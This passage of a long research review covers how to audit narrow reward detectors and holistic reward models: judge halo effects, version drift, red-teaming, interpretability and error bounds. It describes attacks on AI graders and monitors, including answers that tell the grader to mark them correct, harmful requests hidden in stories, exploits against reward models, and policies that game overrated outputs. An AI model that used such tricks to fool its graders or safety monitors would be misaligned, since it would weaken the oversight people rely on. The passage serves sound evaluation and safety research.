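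People can agree on every narrow question and still disagree about which answer is better. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven people who compared two responses said that response A was more cautious and response B more direct, but two preferred A and five preferred B. The paper presents this case as an illustration, so it can't show how often people split this way. It does explain why an auditor could have excellent gold labels for caution and directness and still have no agreed weights for combining them.

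### Halo: verdicts from one call aren't independent

*LLM Judges as Raters* measured halo effects in 12 language models that scored Portuguese essays on five competencies, usually returning all five scores in one call. In a follow-up test of a remedy, six of the cheaper models scored each competency in a separate call. The median correlation between scores that remained after subtracting a statistical model's predictions fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with declines in five of the six models.

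If all of that correlation came from shared errors, the formula for the variance of an average implies that averaging five scores from one call would leave about 45% of the variance of a single score. Averaging five scores from separate calls would leave about 33%, and fully independent errors would leave 20%. The author fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data but added this follow-up later, so it needs to be replicated.

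A judge's verdict on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria are in the same call, even when the response is the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. A company that tests its disclosure detector alone and then puts all three refund questions into one prompt therefore has to test the detector again.

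Separate calls avoid this, so the company can still change one detector without retesting the others. Rao and Callison-Burch made separate calls the default for the language models in their comparison of judges, partly because of the halo effect. But the judge has to read the transcript again for every question, so 20 detectors require 20 readings of each conversation.

People have the same weakness. Teachers can mark each quality of an essay separately (analytic scoring) or give one overall mark (holistic scoring). Separate marks don't guarantee separate judgements, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite research on this halo effect in human ratings going back to Thorndike in 1920.

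*LLM Judges as Raters* directly compares human raters with language models on two sets of English student essays. Two trained people per set had scored several traits of each essay, and the models then scored the same traits. On one set, the remaining correlation between trait scores was 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people, compared with a median of 0.19 for the models. On the other, it was 0.53 and 0.59 for the people and 0.37 for the models.

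These figures suggest that the models had less halo than the trained raters, but the measure is sensitive to which scores are analysed together. When the study analysed the human scores alone, their correlations were only between 0.00 and 0.26. The study treats whether models or people have more halo as unresolved.

If one person labels a transcript for all 20 predicates in a single reading, a bad impression from one fault may affect the other 19 gold labels. If the same fault biases the judge's verdicts in the same way, they will match the labels, and the test will make the detector look better than it is. Having different people label different predicates would reduce this risk but use up some of the time saved by testing several detectors on one transcript.

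### Judges that change between versions

Companies often use a judge through another company's online service, and that company can replace the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same 977 essays, with scores from 0 to 1,000. The average score changed significantly in all five pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The smallest change was 19 points. One older model also became unavailable partway through the study.

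A ranking test can miss a change in strictness. Scores from all 12 models in the study correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the models' average scores differed by up to 219 points. If every score falls by 133 points, the ranking stays the same, but an essay just above a fixed pass mark now fails. A change in strictness can also change a yes-or-no detector's verdicts on borderline cases, moving its false-pass and false-alarm rates in opposite directions.

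Correcting the average doesn't fully solve this. With a pass mark of 600, one strict model failed 56% of all essays even though their human scores were high enough to pass. Using 100 essays with human scores to correct the model's average cut this share to 10%, but raised the share of essays that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

Version changes affect any judge that an outside provider hosts, whether its question is narrow or holistic, but not a holistic reward model, small classifier or piece of code that the company stores and runs itself.

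*LLM Judges as Raters* recommends rescoring a fixed set of essays at regular intervals to catch such changes. In its tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, and detecting the smallest took about 100. Yes-or-no verdicts contain less information than scores out of 1,000, so a detector needs a larger set. If an update raised a detector's miss rate from 0.5% to 5%, a set of 20 known breaches would show no misses 36% of the time. Comparing the judge's probabilities before and after the update could reveal a smaller shift, if the provider makes them available.

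## Whether targeted red-teaming finds more faults in a detector

Someone writes the cases in a test suite in advance. A red-teamer instead watches how the checker responds and keeps changing the case until the checker gets it wrong. For a detector $D$, the attacker is looking for an output $y$ whose verdict differs from its gold label $g(y)$:

$$D(y) \neq g(y)$$

A holistic reward model's scores mean something only in comparison, so here the attacker needs two responses to the same prompt. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, count an attack as successful if the reward $r$ and the true quality $q$ rank the responses in opposite orders:

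$$r(y_1) > r(y_2) \quad \text{while} \quad q(y_1) < q(y_2)$$

$g$ is usually much easier to find out than $q$. Suppose an attacker at the refund desk writes transcripts in which the agent indirectly reveals a customer's fraud flag. The attacker put the disclosure there, so the gold label is "disclosed" before the detector runs, and the attack succeeds if the detector returns "not disclosed". The attacker can also plan to write 300 such transcripts, stop there, and report how many the detector missed.

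Someone attacking the holistic reward model might find a transcript with an unusually high score, but the agent may have done unusually well. A person or another model has to judge whether the transcript is bad. Without that judgment, the attacker can't tell which attacks have worked, and so has no clear point to stop.

The simplest attacks on a narrow question can be scored without anyone reviewing each result. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) replaced students' answers with fixed text, such as "I don't know" or an instruction to mark the answer correct. None of these texts answers the question, so any pass is a mistake. The grader rejected more than 90% of these replacements.

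More elaborate attacks can change the correct verdict on an input as well as the detector's verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested detectors for requests for help with cyberattacks. They had a language model rewrite each request as part of a story. This could have made a harmful request harmless, so an automated rater checked that the chatbot's reply was still harmful. Early runs of a program that searched for better attacks sometimes crashed the server, because the program's scoring rule counted a missing reply as a success, and the team had to change the rule.

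### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues wanted to find responses that a reward model overrates without a person having to guess the fault first. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The attacker earns more for responses that the target reward model $r_1$ scores highly and a second reward model $r_2$ scores badly:

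$$\max_y \; r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

$T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the prompt $x$, and $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12.

The second reward model is useful as an easy first check on response quality, but only in extreme cases. In a simulation that treated a larger reward model's scores as the true quality, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the attacker's responses.

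The researchers then attacked three of the top models on RewardBench and asked people and two language models to judge whether each attack had succeeded. The table shows the share of attacks that each judge confirmed.

| Reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | What the model overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Responses that only repeat the prompt |
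| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Long texts with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Text without punctuation |

The success rate for the 70-billion-parameter model depends heavily on the judge. With Llama as the only judge, it would have been less than a third of the rate with human judges. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have fooled the language models too. The test was also stricter for the language models, because their preference counted only if they chose the same response whichever one came first.

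Nobody had to list these faults in advance, and few people writing a rubric would have thought to forbid gibberish in the middle of a long answer. But the attacks hardly worked on models other than their target, so each reward model needs its own search.

To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 comparisons in which an ordinary response beats an attack response, trained a new model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. A policy trained with a repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained with a conventional reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so an ordinary ranking test would have shown little of the repair.

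Adding many more attack responses made the trained policy worse, possibly because the responses were too similar. The whole process took three times as much compute as ordinary training. The attacker searches for responses on which the two reward models disagree, so it can miss a bad response that both overrate.

### Aiming at one fault in a holistic model

A tester who already suspects a particular fault can also test for it in a holistic reward model. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a reward model on comparisons in which the better responses tended to contain the word "AI". To test whether it had learned to reward the word itself, they had a language model write two responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. They instructed it to make the two equally helpful, safe and long, but to use "AI" often in only one.

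The reward model scored the version with the keyword higher in 76.9% of pairs. This test doesn't need a judge for each pair, because a model that ignored the word shouldn't favour it so consistently. The versions weren't perfectly matched, but the mismatch makes the reward model's preference for the word look worse. In a similar comparison, GPT-4.1 chose the version without the keyword 79.4% of the time, perhaps because repeating the word made the text awkward.

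Four reward models from other developers passed the test, scoring the keyword version higher in only 12.9% to 30.3% of pairs. Yet when the researchers used these models to pick the best of several responses from a policy whose better responses tended to contain "AI", the word still became more common. One of the four, Skywork-Reward, gave these average scores:

| Responses | With "AI" | Without "AI" |
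|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs written for the test | 3.18 | 7.70 |
| The policy's own responses | −6.34 | −37.4 |

The test correctly showed that Skywork-Reward doesn't favour the word itself. But in the policy's own responses, the word tended to appear in better answers, so any reward that favours better answers would favour responses containing it. A reward built from detectors would do the same unless one of the detectors looked for the word.

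In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) aimed a longer search at one quality, harmfulness. For each disguised harmful request, an attacking model wrote a harmful reply and a safe one. The researchers then checked whether the policy complied with the request and whether its holistic reward model gave the harmful reply a high score. In the first round, 63.5% of attempts exposed a fault in the policy, the reward model or both. After they retrained the policy and the reward model, 4.3% did.

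A language model acted as referee, and only had to label each reply as harmful or not. On a sample of 100 replies, three human annotators agreed with all of its "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. Many of the faults left after retraining involved requests where people could reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful. Refereeing is therefore easy when the question is clear, even if the model under attack is holistic.

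### Attacks on written criteria

A reward split into broad criteria still needs a referee. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) studies criteria that a judge can reuse across many prompts. It warns that a judge told to look for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days.

In their test, an attacking model reads one criterion and writes a response that should score highly while violating what the criterion is meant to require. A separate model, the verifier, then judges whether the response is a violation, without seeing the score or the attacker's strategy. At first, 46.4% of attacks succeeded, meaning that they scored highly and the verifier confirmed the violation. After the researchers reworded the criteria to block such attacks, 36.0% still succeeded.

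Agreement among three judges hardly changed, from 0.531 to 0.519, where 1 is perfect agreement. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that a criterion resists attack, since the same response can fool all the judges. The judges in this study scored each criterion from 0 to 10, and many of the criteria were probably too broad to have agreed answers. The results are weaker evidence about plain questions, such as whether the agent verified a customer.

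An attacker can also target flaws that the criteria don't cover. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for responses that meet every criterion in a rubric but are still poor. In one example, the rubric checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France, and the response does so but places Paris in Asia. The judge's verdict on the criterion is correct, so comparing it with a gold label would not expose the problem. A separate quality judge has to confirm that the error is real and serious, much as a referee does for a holistic reward model.

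Another model then revises the rubric. The search stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. This rule only limits the effort spent, so when the search ends, the rubric can still have gaps that the attacker never found.

The attacks improved the rubrics. Across nine sets of response pairs, rubrics that a language model wrote straight from the prompt picked the better response 70.1% of the time. Accuracy was 72.8% when the system wrote sample responses and revised the rubrics without trying to exploit them, and 77.1% with the full attack.

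*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses a similar attack to measure how much a rubric leaves out. GPT-4o writes an answer that should satisfy the rubric but be poor in ways the rubric doesn't cover, then rates that answer from 0 to 10. A high rating counts as a sign that the rubric has few gaps. It could also mean that GPT-4o isn't good at writing bad answers on purpose. Because GPT-4o both writes and rates the answer, it may also overlook the same faults in both roles.

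### Probes on unfamiliar data

Kramár and colleagues' detectors are probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes check users' prompts, so their results are only indirect evidence about detectors that score a policy's outputs. The researchers tested the probes on several kinds of attack separately. The table gives the percentage of attacks that four of the probes missed.

| Detector | Short prompts | Very long prompts | Conversations | Known jailbreaks | Requests hidden in stories |
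|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| The researchers' selected probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

An attention probe gives some words more weight than others, but in a prompt of hundreds of thousands of words, harmless text can still outweigh a short harmful request. The selected probe instead bases its score on the most suspicious short stretch of text. This cut misses on very long prompts from 88% to 3%, even though the researchers had trained the probe only on shorter ones.

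In this case, a specific test led to a specific repair, but the repair also raised false alarms on harmless conversations about security from 3.3% to 11.5%. The selected probe still missed 42% of requests hidden in stories, and no detector in the study did best on every kind of data.

An overall figure could easily hide this. The selected probe's weighted error was only 2.6%, partly because the formula gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. That weighting may suit a company with very few malicious users, but an auditor who saw only the 2.6% could not tell which attacks get through.

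Testing a detector on old attacks can also make it look safer than it is. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested similar probes at Anthropic, partly on prompts from people who had been attacking other classifiers. They advise against taking the results at face value until red-teamers have attacked the probes directly and adapted to them.

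Even a harmless change of style can make a probe fail. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes that try to detect when a language model is deceiving someone. Such probes often have an AUC above 0.96 on clean test data, and Kumar's reached at least 0.998 on four sizes of the Gemma 3 model. When Kumar told the models to answer in eight different styles, such as poetic, sarcastic or formal, the average AUC for the largest model (27 billion parameters) fell to 0.485, about the same as guessing.

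Training on four of the styles raised the average on the other four to 0.983. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.979 in the same test. This suggests that the original training data was too narrow, but the varied training explains only part of the improvement in the 27-billion-parameter model's probe. For this test, Kumar read the activations at a different layer, where a probe without the extra training already averaged 0.921. The varied training accounts for the rise from 0.921 to 0.983, and most of the rise to 0.921 seems to come from the change of layer.

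Even an AUC of 0.983 may not be good enough in practice. Cunningham and colleagues point out that ordinary AUC doesn't reliably show how a detector performs when false alarms must be very rare.

Kumar's gold labels are also doubtful. The "deceptive" examples came from telling the model to lie, but it may have answered correctly anyway in 29% to 41% of them. The probes scored these examples almost the same as successful lies, so they may detect the instruction to deceive rather than deception. If the probes are meant to detect deceptive answers, the test may have counted many false alarms as correct verdicts. A red-teamer would have to decide what the probes should detect before counting their faults.

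### What an unsuccessful search shows

The number of faults a search finds depends on the attack as well as the target. In Bukharin and colleagues' simulation, Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 prompts, while an older attack that rewrites responses in different styles succeeded on none, so a team that tried only the older attack would have reported no faults.

A search for faults also can't reveal how common they are. Suppose a detector gives the wrong verdict on one ordinary output in 10,000. Testing 300 random outputs would find a fault only about 3% of the time. If 5% of a skilled attacker's attempts succeed, 60 independent attempts would find at least one fault about 95% of the time. But we can't infer the error rate on ordinary outputs from the attacker's success rate, which also depends on skill. A less skilled attacker might succeed in 0.1% of attempts against the same detector. The confidence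 bounds for unit tests don't help here, because they apply only to the kind of cases the tester sampled.

As with unit tests, a repaired model needs to be tested with new attacks. The fall to 4.3% in *ARES* and the failure of Adv-RM's attacks after two rounds both come from repeating the search that supplied the training data for the repair, so a different attacker might still find many faults.

None of these studies ran the same attacker against a detector and a holistic reward model with the same number of attempts. The highest success rates came from attacks on holistic models, but the attackers, referees and definitions of success all differed. The evidence therefore doesn't show that attackers find more faults in detectors. It better supports the weaker claim that they can confirm a fault with less effort when the question has a clear answer.

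Easy confirmation matters because training also pushes a policy toward outputs that the reward overrates. The policy earns the reward whether or not the verdict is correct, so no one has to confirm the faults it exploits. A narrow detector can also be an easier target, because the policy only has to produce whatever triggers a "yes" to one question. The medical-advice runs described earlier scored about 150,000 responses each, while the human judges of Adv-RM's attacks checked about 50 pairs per method for each reward model. An auditor who can get gold labels from account records could check far more attempts than those judges did.

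## Whether the inside of a narrow detector is easier to read

Red-teaming can only find a fault that one of the attempts triggers. Reading a checker's internals might reveal the fault even if nobody thinks of the right attempt. Suppose the refund desk's identity detector passes every test, but only because the agent in the test transcripts greets verified customers by first name. An auditor who could see what drives the verdicts would notice this before a policy learned to greet everyone by first name.

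To do this, the auditor needs a complete list of the features that affect the verdict, such as a matching zip code or a friendly tone. The list has to be complete because the features nobody expected matter most. It also has to be limited to features that cause the verdict. If greetings merely tend to appear in verified conversations, they don't belong on the list, because removing one shouldn't change the verdict.

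### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers have learned a fair amount about holistic reward models without looking inside them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, word fragment or symbol in a language model's vocabulary, and these models had vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

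Even two models from the same developer gave very different results. One gave its highest scores to words like "love" and "wonder", and its lowest to violent words and slurs. The other gave its highest score to "freedom" and most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. It also gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in the vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appeared mainly in the rejected responses in the training data.

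Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive each word was, the researchers found this effect in five of the ten models, and in eight when they asked for the worst thing ever. A word's frequency has nothing to do with whether it is a good answer, so its effect on the score is the kind of problem an auditor hopes to find.

The search covers every possible reply only if replies are limited to one token. Even the smaller vocabulary allows more than 16 billion two-token replies, and a refund transcript may have thousands of tokens. But the company could run the same search on its disclosure detector, and the results would be easier to judge. Hardly any single token could disclose a customer's private data, so nearly every "yes" would be a false alarm.

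### Sparse autoencoders

Inside a language model, a list of a few thousand numbers represents each token at each layer. These numbers are the activations, and most of them have no obvious meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b)\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

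Here $a$ is the original list and $z$ is the longer one. TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and $b$ until the reconstruction $\hat a$ is close to $a$. Because each reconstruction can use only a few entries, researchers hope that each entry will correspond to one recognisable feature. They label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

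Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one of these into a holistic reward model called SARM. They kept the lower half of a Llama 3 network, put the first half of the autoencoder on top, and trained a final layer to calculate the score from the features:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. An auditor can therefore list the 192 or fewer terms that add up exactly to the score. SARM also scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model with more parameters, so the readable final step didn't make it less accurate.

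But the list is only as useful as its labels, which GPT-4o wrote after seeing texts that activated each feature. It labelled one feature with a positive weight as ethical considerations, yet one of the texts was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A response might therefore get a little extra reward for a stock closing line, which an auditor would not guess from the label. A feature for derogatory and offensive language activated on a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the same problem in ordinary language models, where a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might activate on text with no logical connection to religion.

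The researchers also changed the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety. Scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and hardly moved for other responses. This shows the feature is active mostly where it should be. The experiment doesn't test the other features or show how the 16 layers underneath produce this one. Those layers also changed during reward training while the autoencoder stayed fixed, so a feature that began with one clear meaning may have lost it.

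In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find bad training data. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly about safety. They then looked for features whose activity differed greatly between the preferred and rejected responses, and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety. They used these features to score how strongly each comparison favoured the safer response.

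To test the scores, they reversed or removed some of the comparisons and trained new reward models. The table shows accuracy on two parts of the original RewardBench.

| Change to the training data | 1B model: safety | 1B model: chat | 3B model: safety | 3B model: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Reverse 5% at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Reverse the 5% that most favoured safety | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
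| Remove 4% at random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Remove the 4% that least favoured safety | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |

Reversing the selected comparisons greatly harmed safety without harming chat, so the features identified which comparisons taught safety. Removing the worst comparisons helped a little. But Shi and colleagues never switched off a feature inside a reward model to see whether the model's scores changed. The results support using features to clean training data, but they don't show how much the model relied on those features for its scores.

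### A feature that tracked the wrong thing

A feature is easy to mislabel when the examples differ in more than one way. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, as it processed these attempts.

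A small set of features seemed to separate good reasoning from bad. The separation scored 0.79 on a scale where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and values near 0 mean overlapping ones. However, the researchers had chosen those features because they differed between the groups. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005.

The groups also differed in obvious ways. For example, 99% of the high-reward attempts had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others. A simple classifier that used only length, whether there was a boxed answer, and whether the reasoning section was properly closed had an AUC of about 0.70, though with a wide margin of error. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.75 on new examples. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly tracked whether an attempt was complete.

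An auditor can still misread a feature when the detector's question is narrow. In the refund desk's logs, conversations with verified customers may mostly have finished, while those with unverified customers broke off early. A feature for "conversation finished" would then look like a feature for "identity verified". Contrast pairs that differ only in whether the customer was verified would reveal the difference.

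### Explaining scores by rewriting responses

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. For example, the explanation might be that the higher-scoring response uses more formal language. To check it, another model makes the lower-scoring response more formal and the higher-scoring one less formal, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

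The researchers used the results of these checks to train the explainer further. On three reward models, even the best explainer's claims passed both checks only 41% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. The method also gives no information about features that the explainer never proposes.

It still helped the researchers identify six possible biases in one model, RM-Mistral-7B, from 50 pairs of responses: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, covering more than the user asked, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. They then rewrote rejected responses to add these qualities and trained three reward models to keep preferring the better response. The table shows the results on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks.

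| Reward model | Before | After training on ordinary comparisons | After training on the rewritten ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The same amount of ordinary data produced 60% to 71% of the improvement, so knowing the biases accounts for only the other 29% to 40%. General accuracy on another benchmark, JudgeBench, changed by less than 2 points in either direction.

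This method needs only the scores, so an auditor could use it on a prompted judge or any other detector. A narrow question would make the results easier to interpret. In a holistic reward model, it isn't obvious that a preference for precise statements of uncertainty is a bias, because honest uncertainty makes many answers better. The identity detector is meant to judge only whether the agent verified the customer. Tone and length have no bearing on that, so if either one changes the verdict, the auditor has found a fault.

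### What can be read in each kind of detector

Detectors written in code are the easiest for an auditor to read. A detector that looks up the "identity verified" field may be three lines long, and anyone who reads them can see that nothing else affects the verdict. If a language model fills in that field, though, the auditor still has to examine how the model does so, which is most of the work.

A small neural network is harder to read, but a program can sometimes prove facts about it, a process known as formal verification. Suppose a network receives two numbers between 0 and 1, for how well the customer's name ($m$) and zip code ($c$) match the account. It calculates

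$$s = 2\max(0,\,m+c-1) - \max(0,\,m-c)$$

and answers "verified" if $s$ is above 1. The company wants to be sure that this never happens when $c$ is 0.4 or less. In that case $m+c-1$ is at most 0.4, so the first term is at most 0.8. The second term can only lower the score. This proves the claim for every possible input, which no number of tests could do.

Now suppose the limit for $c$ is 0.6. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 1.2, which is too high to prove the claim. But $s$ can't get that high, because a large first term requires a large $m$, which also makes the second term large. If the program considers $m \ge c$ and $m < c$ separately, it finds a true maximum of 0.8, and the claim holds. Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to $2^{300}$, although good verification programs rule out most cases without checking them individually.

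In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of networks of about that size, which had only five inputs and were designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They also showed that the general problem of verifying such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all networks. Later programs have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they mostly prove that tiny changes to one particular image can't change its label.

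The kind of claim is as important as the size of the network. "Never answer 'verified' when $c$ is below 0.6" is a statement about numbers, but no such formula defines all the transcripts in which an agent failed to verify someone. A person would have to define that set precisely before a program could check the claim, even if the program could handle a full language model.

A linear probe looks simple because it consists of one weight for each activation:

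$$p = \sigma(w\cdot a + b)$$

But as with ArmoRM's scores, the probe's weights mean little without an explanation of the activations. The scoring layer of a typical holistic reward model also multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so the formula doesn't make the probe easier to read. A sparse autoencoder could help explain either one.

A prompted language model uses the same parameters to answer "Was this a good reply?" and "Did the agent verify the customer?", and only the prompt and resulting activations change. The narrower question might use a simpler part of the network, but an auditor would have to show that for each question. *reward-lens* argues that a single-score model is easier to analyse than a text generator, which would even favour the holistic design here.

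### Labelled scores can carry unlabelled information

Concept bottleneck models are meant to make a prediction readable by breaking it into labelled steps. In a medical version, one part scores an X-ray for concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. A second part predicts how severe the arthritis is from those scores alone. A reward built from detectors has much the same structure, with the detectors' verdicts in place of the concept scores.

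A detector's label can mislead if its score can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose the company trains its identity detector together with the final reward, using staff preferences. Staff like polite agents, but there is no detector for politeness. The identity detector could learn to give 0.99 to polite agents who verified the customer and 0.90 to curt agents who did the same. Both scores count as "yes", so the detector would pass all its unit tests. But if the reward multiplies the score by 10, polite agents earn 0.9 extra points for politeness under the label "identity verified".

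Researchers call this concept leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that the scores in such models can contain information beyond their labelled concepts, and that the obvious remedies don't fully prevent it. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes most of the room for extra information, but it would also discard the differences in probability that probably helped Mu and colleagues' weaker graders rank replies correctly.

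Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards also use probabilities, but they are less exposed to leakage. The grader stayed fixed while the weights were fitted, so the fitting couldn't add hidden information to its answers. Its probabilities might still have depended on tone from the start. An auditor can test for this by checking whether the detector's probability rises with politeness among transcripts in which the agent verified the customer.

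### How readable single neurons are

A neuron is one unit in a layer, and when active it adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several studies in 2026 challenged that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

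Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, his preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that this figure isn't comparable to the Qwen3-32B estimate. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL is about 70%, from a sample of 500 neurons.

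Work at Anthropic points to the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron did add the name "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel, although its automatically generated description didn't mention the name.

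Single neurons can serve as detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons that respond to harmful text. These usually detected it better than a keyword search but less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training. Someone auditing a reward would want to do something similar.

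If these results hold for reward models, they make both designs easier to audit, because prompted judges, probes and holistic reward models all rely on networks of this type. But the results don't yet provide a complete list of features. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and doubts that reading neurons can guarantee a complete account of a network. The remaining few percent can also include many entries. A network with a million neurons has two million entries in Cammarata's count, and 2% of them would be 40,000.

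### Which kind of narrowness helps

Whether a narrow detector is easier to read than a holistic reward model depends mainly on its size, including any network that supplies a probe's activations. By that standard, short programs and some small networks are easier to read. There is little support for saying the same of prompted judges, which assess most of the criteria in the rubric literature.

A restricted input helps because it limits what a hidden feature could depend on. A detector that receives five yes-or-no fields can't respond to tone unless one of the fields reflects it. A narrow question makes it easier to decide whether a feature found in a large network should be there, though it doesn't make the network more readable.

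To test whether narrowness makes a model easier to read, researchers could train a holistic reward model and a narrow detector from the same language model, with the same misleading shortcut in the training data. The shortcut could be a keyword, like the "AI" that Hahm and colleagues' reward model learned to favour. Auditors who didn't know about the shortcut would have equal time to find it in each model. No published study appears to have tried this.

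## Whether audited parts make an audited reward

Suppose every detector at the refund desk has passed its audit, and the auditor knows how often each one is wrong. The auditor still has to work out how often the combined reward is wrong.

### What the error rates guarantee

If detector $i$ gives a wrong verdict on a share $p_i$ of conversations, then

$$P(\text{at least one wrong verdict}) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i$$

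The share of conversations where at least one detector is wrong is at most the sum of the detectors' error rates. This is called the union bound, and it holds however the errors are related. If three detectors are each wrong on 0.5% of conversations, at most 1.5% of conversations get a wrong verdict. With 20 detectors that are each wrong on 1%, the bound is 20%. The actual share would be 18.2% if the errors were independent, and 1% if all the detectors failed on the same conversations.

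The error rates must be measured on the kind of conversations that the reward will score. Each rate must also cover a whole conversation, because a detector that runs on every turn has many chances to fail. The bound covers only the detectors' verdicts, so the reward can be wrong even when every detector is right if the rule rewards the wrong combination of verdicts.

The damage from a wrong verdict depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Suppose 20 detectors each miss 1% of faults and raise false alarms on 1% of good outputs. If an output must pass all 20, one with a single fault gets through at most 1% of the time, because the detector for that fault has to miss it. But false alarms add up, so up to 20% of faultless outputs fail.

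In a weighted sum, a wrong verdict changes the score only by that detector's weight. The average error in the score is at most

$$\frac{\sum_i |w_i|\,p_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

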